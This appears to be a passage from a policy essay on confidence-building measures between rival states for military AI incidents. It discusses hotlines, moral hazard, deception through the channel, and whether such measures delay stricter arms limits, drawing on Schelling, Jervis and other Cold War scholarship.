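A government that gets regular notices and polite replies might relax its guard. It might also take more risks because it expects to be able to use a hotline to get out of a crisis. Jervis thinks that fear of events getting out of control was the main reason for caution in the Cold War, and that leaders who believed confrontations were quite safe would feel freer to provoke them. Schelling and Morton Halperin had accepted part of this argument in their 1961 book, *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Jervis quotes. They wrote that agreements which made local wars less likely to spread might also make them more likely to start, but that this could be worth accepting to avoid a total war.

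Jervis doubts that measures could ever succeed so well, because armed forces are too complicated for leaders to remove nearly all the danger. His reply is convincing for a nuclear crisis but less so for drones, because governments already treat the loss of a drone as less serious than the loss of a pilot. If they also had a smooth procedure for settling drone incidents, some might decide that harassing a rival's drones carried no risk. Annual reviews could help by counting such incidents. A yearly rise would be a reason to tighten the rules, even if both sides settled every incident peacefully.

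Partial transparency could also falsely reassure governments. Two navies might exchange notices about their boats for ten years without trouble and conclude that they had military AI under control, even though each headquarters had come to depend on software that the notices didn't cover.

### Spying and lying through the channel

Confidence-building measures always give away some intelligence. Schelling listed three drawbacks of revealing one's true strength: it can help an enemy choose targets, it ends any bluff about being stronger, and it removes the chance of secretly getting ahead. He thought states had to accept the last two to have arms control. He also noted that ancient rulers exchanged spies because a ruler would believe what his own man had seen.

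He suggested a modern version, in which Soviet observers would live at strategic points around the United States so that they could see for themselves what was happening in a crisis and report home at once. Rivals who refuse inspection would not accept observers on their bases, but they might accept one liaison officer in each other's office for AI incidents. The officer would see no software, but could report whether the staff were surprised by an intrusion and were working to stop it. Host governments would treat such officers as spies and might stage what they see.

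Governments can also lie through the channel, and Puscas lists deception among the common problems of confidence-building measures. Unlike an ordinary lie to the press, a false message through the channel reduces the value of the sender's later messages. In the example above, where guilty governments rarely sent a detailed message, a victim who received one still saw an 11% chance that the sender was guilty. If the victim had once caught the sender in a detailed lie and now thought it would lie half the time when guilty, a true message after the next accident would leave that chance at 38%.

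Losing credibility by lying on the hotline matters to a government that expects to have accidents of its own and to need others to believe it. That prospect does not deter a government about to start a war, since it will no longer care about its reputation on the hotline after the first strike. The channel is therefore least reliable just before an attack. A government that receives a reassuring message should ask what the sender would gain from a lie that worked for only a day. If the answer is a surprise attack, it should believe only the parts of the message it can check.

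### What happens when relations worsen?

States can easily abandon confidence-building measures. Puscas notes that they sometimes carry out only the parts they like, or change course when domestic politics shift. Shoker and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, since governments may be more willing to join if they know they can withdraw in protest. China withdrew from maritime safety talks in protest in 2022, but Russia kept giving notice of missile launches after it invaded Ukraine.

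It is harder to show that lasting measures also prevent incidents. The evidence comes mainly from individual cases. The best known is the record of incidents between the US and Soviet navies after their 1972 agreement, but the incident counts do not include how often the navies met. A statistical test would need counts of both encounters and incidents, preferably from several pairs of rivals with and without an agreement.

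Even that comparison could mislead, because governments that are getting along better are more likely to sign agreements and also less likely to clash. Jervis, for example, attributes the rapid progress of arms control under Gorbachev more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to clever proposals or new technology. A researcher who compared the years before and after an agreement from that period would give the agreement too much credit.

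Schelling gave a reason to keep measures ready even when nobody is using them. He thought that in a crisis where war seemed imminent, two governments that had never taken arms control very seriously might suddenly want it within hours. They could succeed only if they had already worked out procedures, trained people and prepared equipment. Much of the preparation would be intellectual, such as deciding how to reassure the other side after a false alarm and what to demand in return.

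Governments could apply this to AI incidents by keeping the communication channel running when political talks stop. If Beijing cancelled a round of talks over Taiwan, both sides could still keep the duty officers, message formats and weekly test calls. The cancellation would register the protest, and the channel would still work when it was needed. China might object that the United States would then feel free to behave worse, since nothing it did would close the line. China could respond to worse behavior by cutting something else that Washington values.

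### Would stricter limits come sooner without them?

Governments may adopt confidence-building measures because they are easier than real limits, and then claim to have dealt with the problem. Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argued that advocates had oversold them, underrated the obstacles to meaningful agreements, and ignored the political and military consequences. She concluded that these measures take as much effort and painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states, can fail just as easily, and achieve less.

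According to *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (Fisher 1998), part of her complaint was that specialists in regional security tended to relabel too many ordinary state initiatives as confidence-building measures. The same could happen with AI. A trade dialogue that mentions AI safety, or a conference between universities, may be worthwhile, but a government that counts each of them as a confidence-building measure can report steady progress without changing how its military operates.

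Cold War history gives only weak support to the idea that modest measures displace stricter ones. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, writes that confidence-building measures were clearly secondary to formal arms control between Washington and Moscow, although he considers them essential to the improvement in relations. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on long-range missiles the day after their navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, so the smaller agreement evidently had not used up the political will for the larger one. Confidence-building measures became the preferred tool for preventing accidental wars only after the Soviet Union collapsed, mostly in regions that had no comparable arms control to delay.

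Schelling had a different objection to defending modest measures as steps toward disarmament. He wanted governments to judge each measure by whether it made war less likely, and warned that the answer could change quickly. A satellite that gave both sides useful warning one year might help them find targets the next. An AI measure could carry a similar risk, since radio codes that let a captain contact an uncrewed boat might later help an enemy take control of it. Each agreement should therefore have a date on which both sides review it or let it lapse.

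The strength of the objection about delay depends on the limit. Rivals currently have no acceptable way to verify a strict limit on software inside weapons and headquarters, so a hotline or an exchange of notices is probably not delaying one. The objection is much stronger for limits that outsiders can partly check, such as keeping uncrewed craft out of a disputed area or keeping nuclear weapons off them. A government that responds to a proposal for such a limit by offering only a hotline should have to explain why it won't accept the limit as well.
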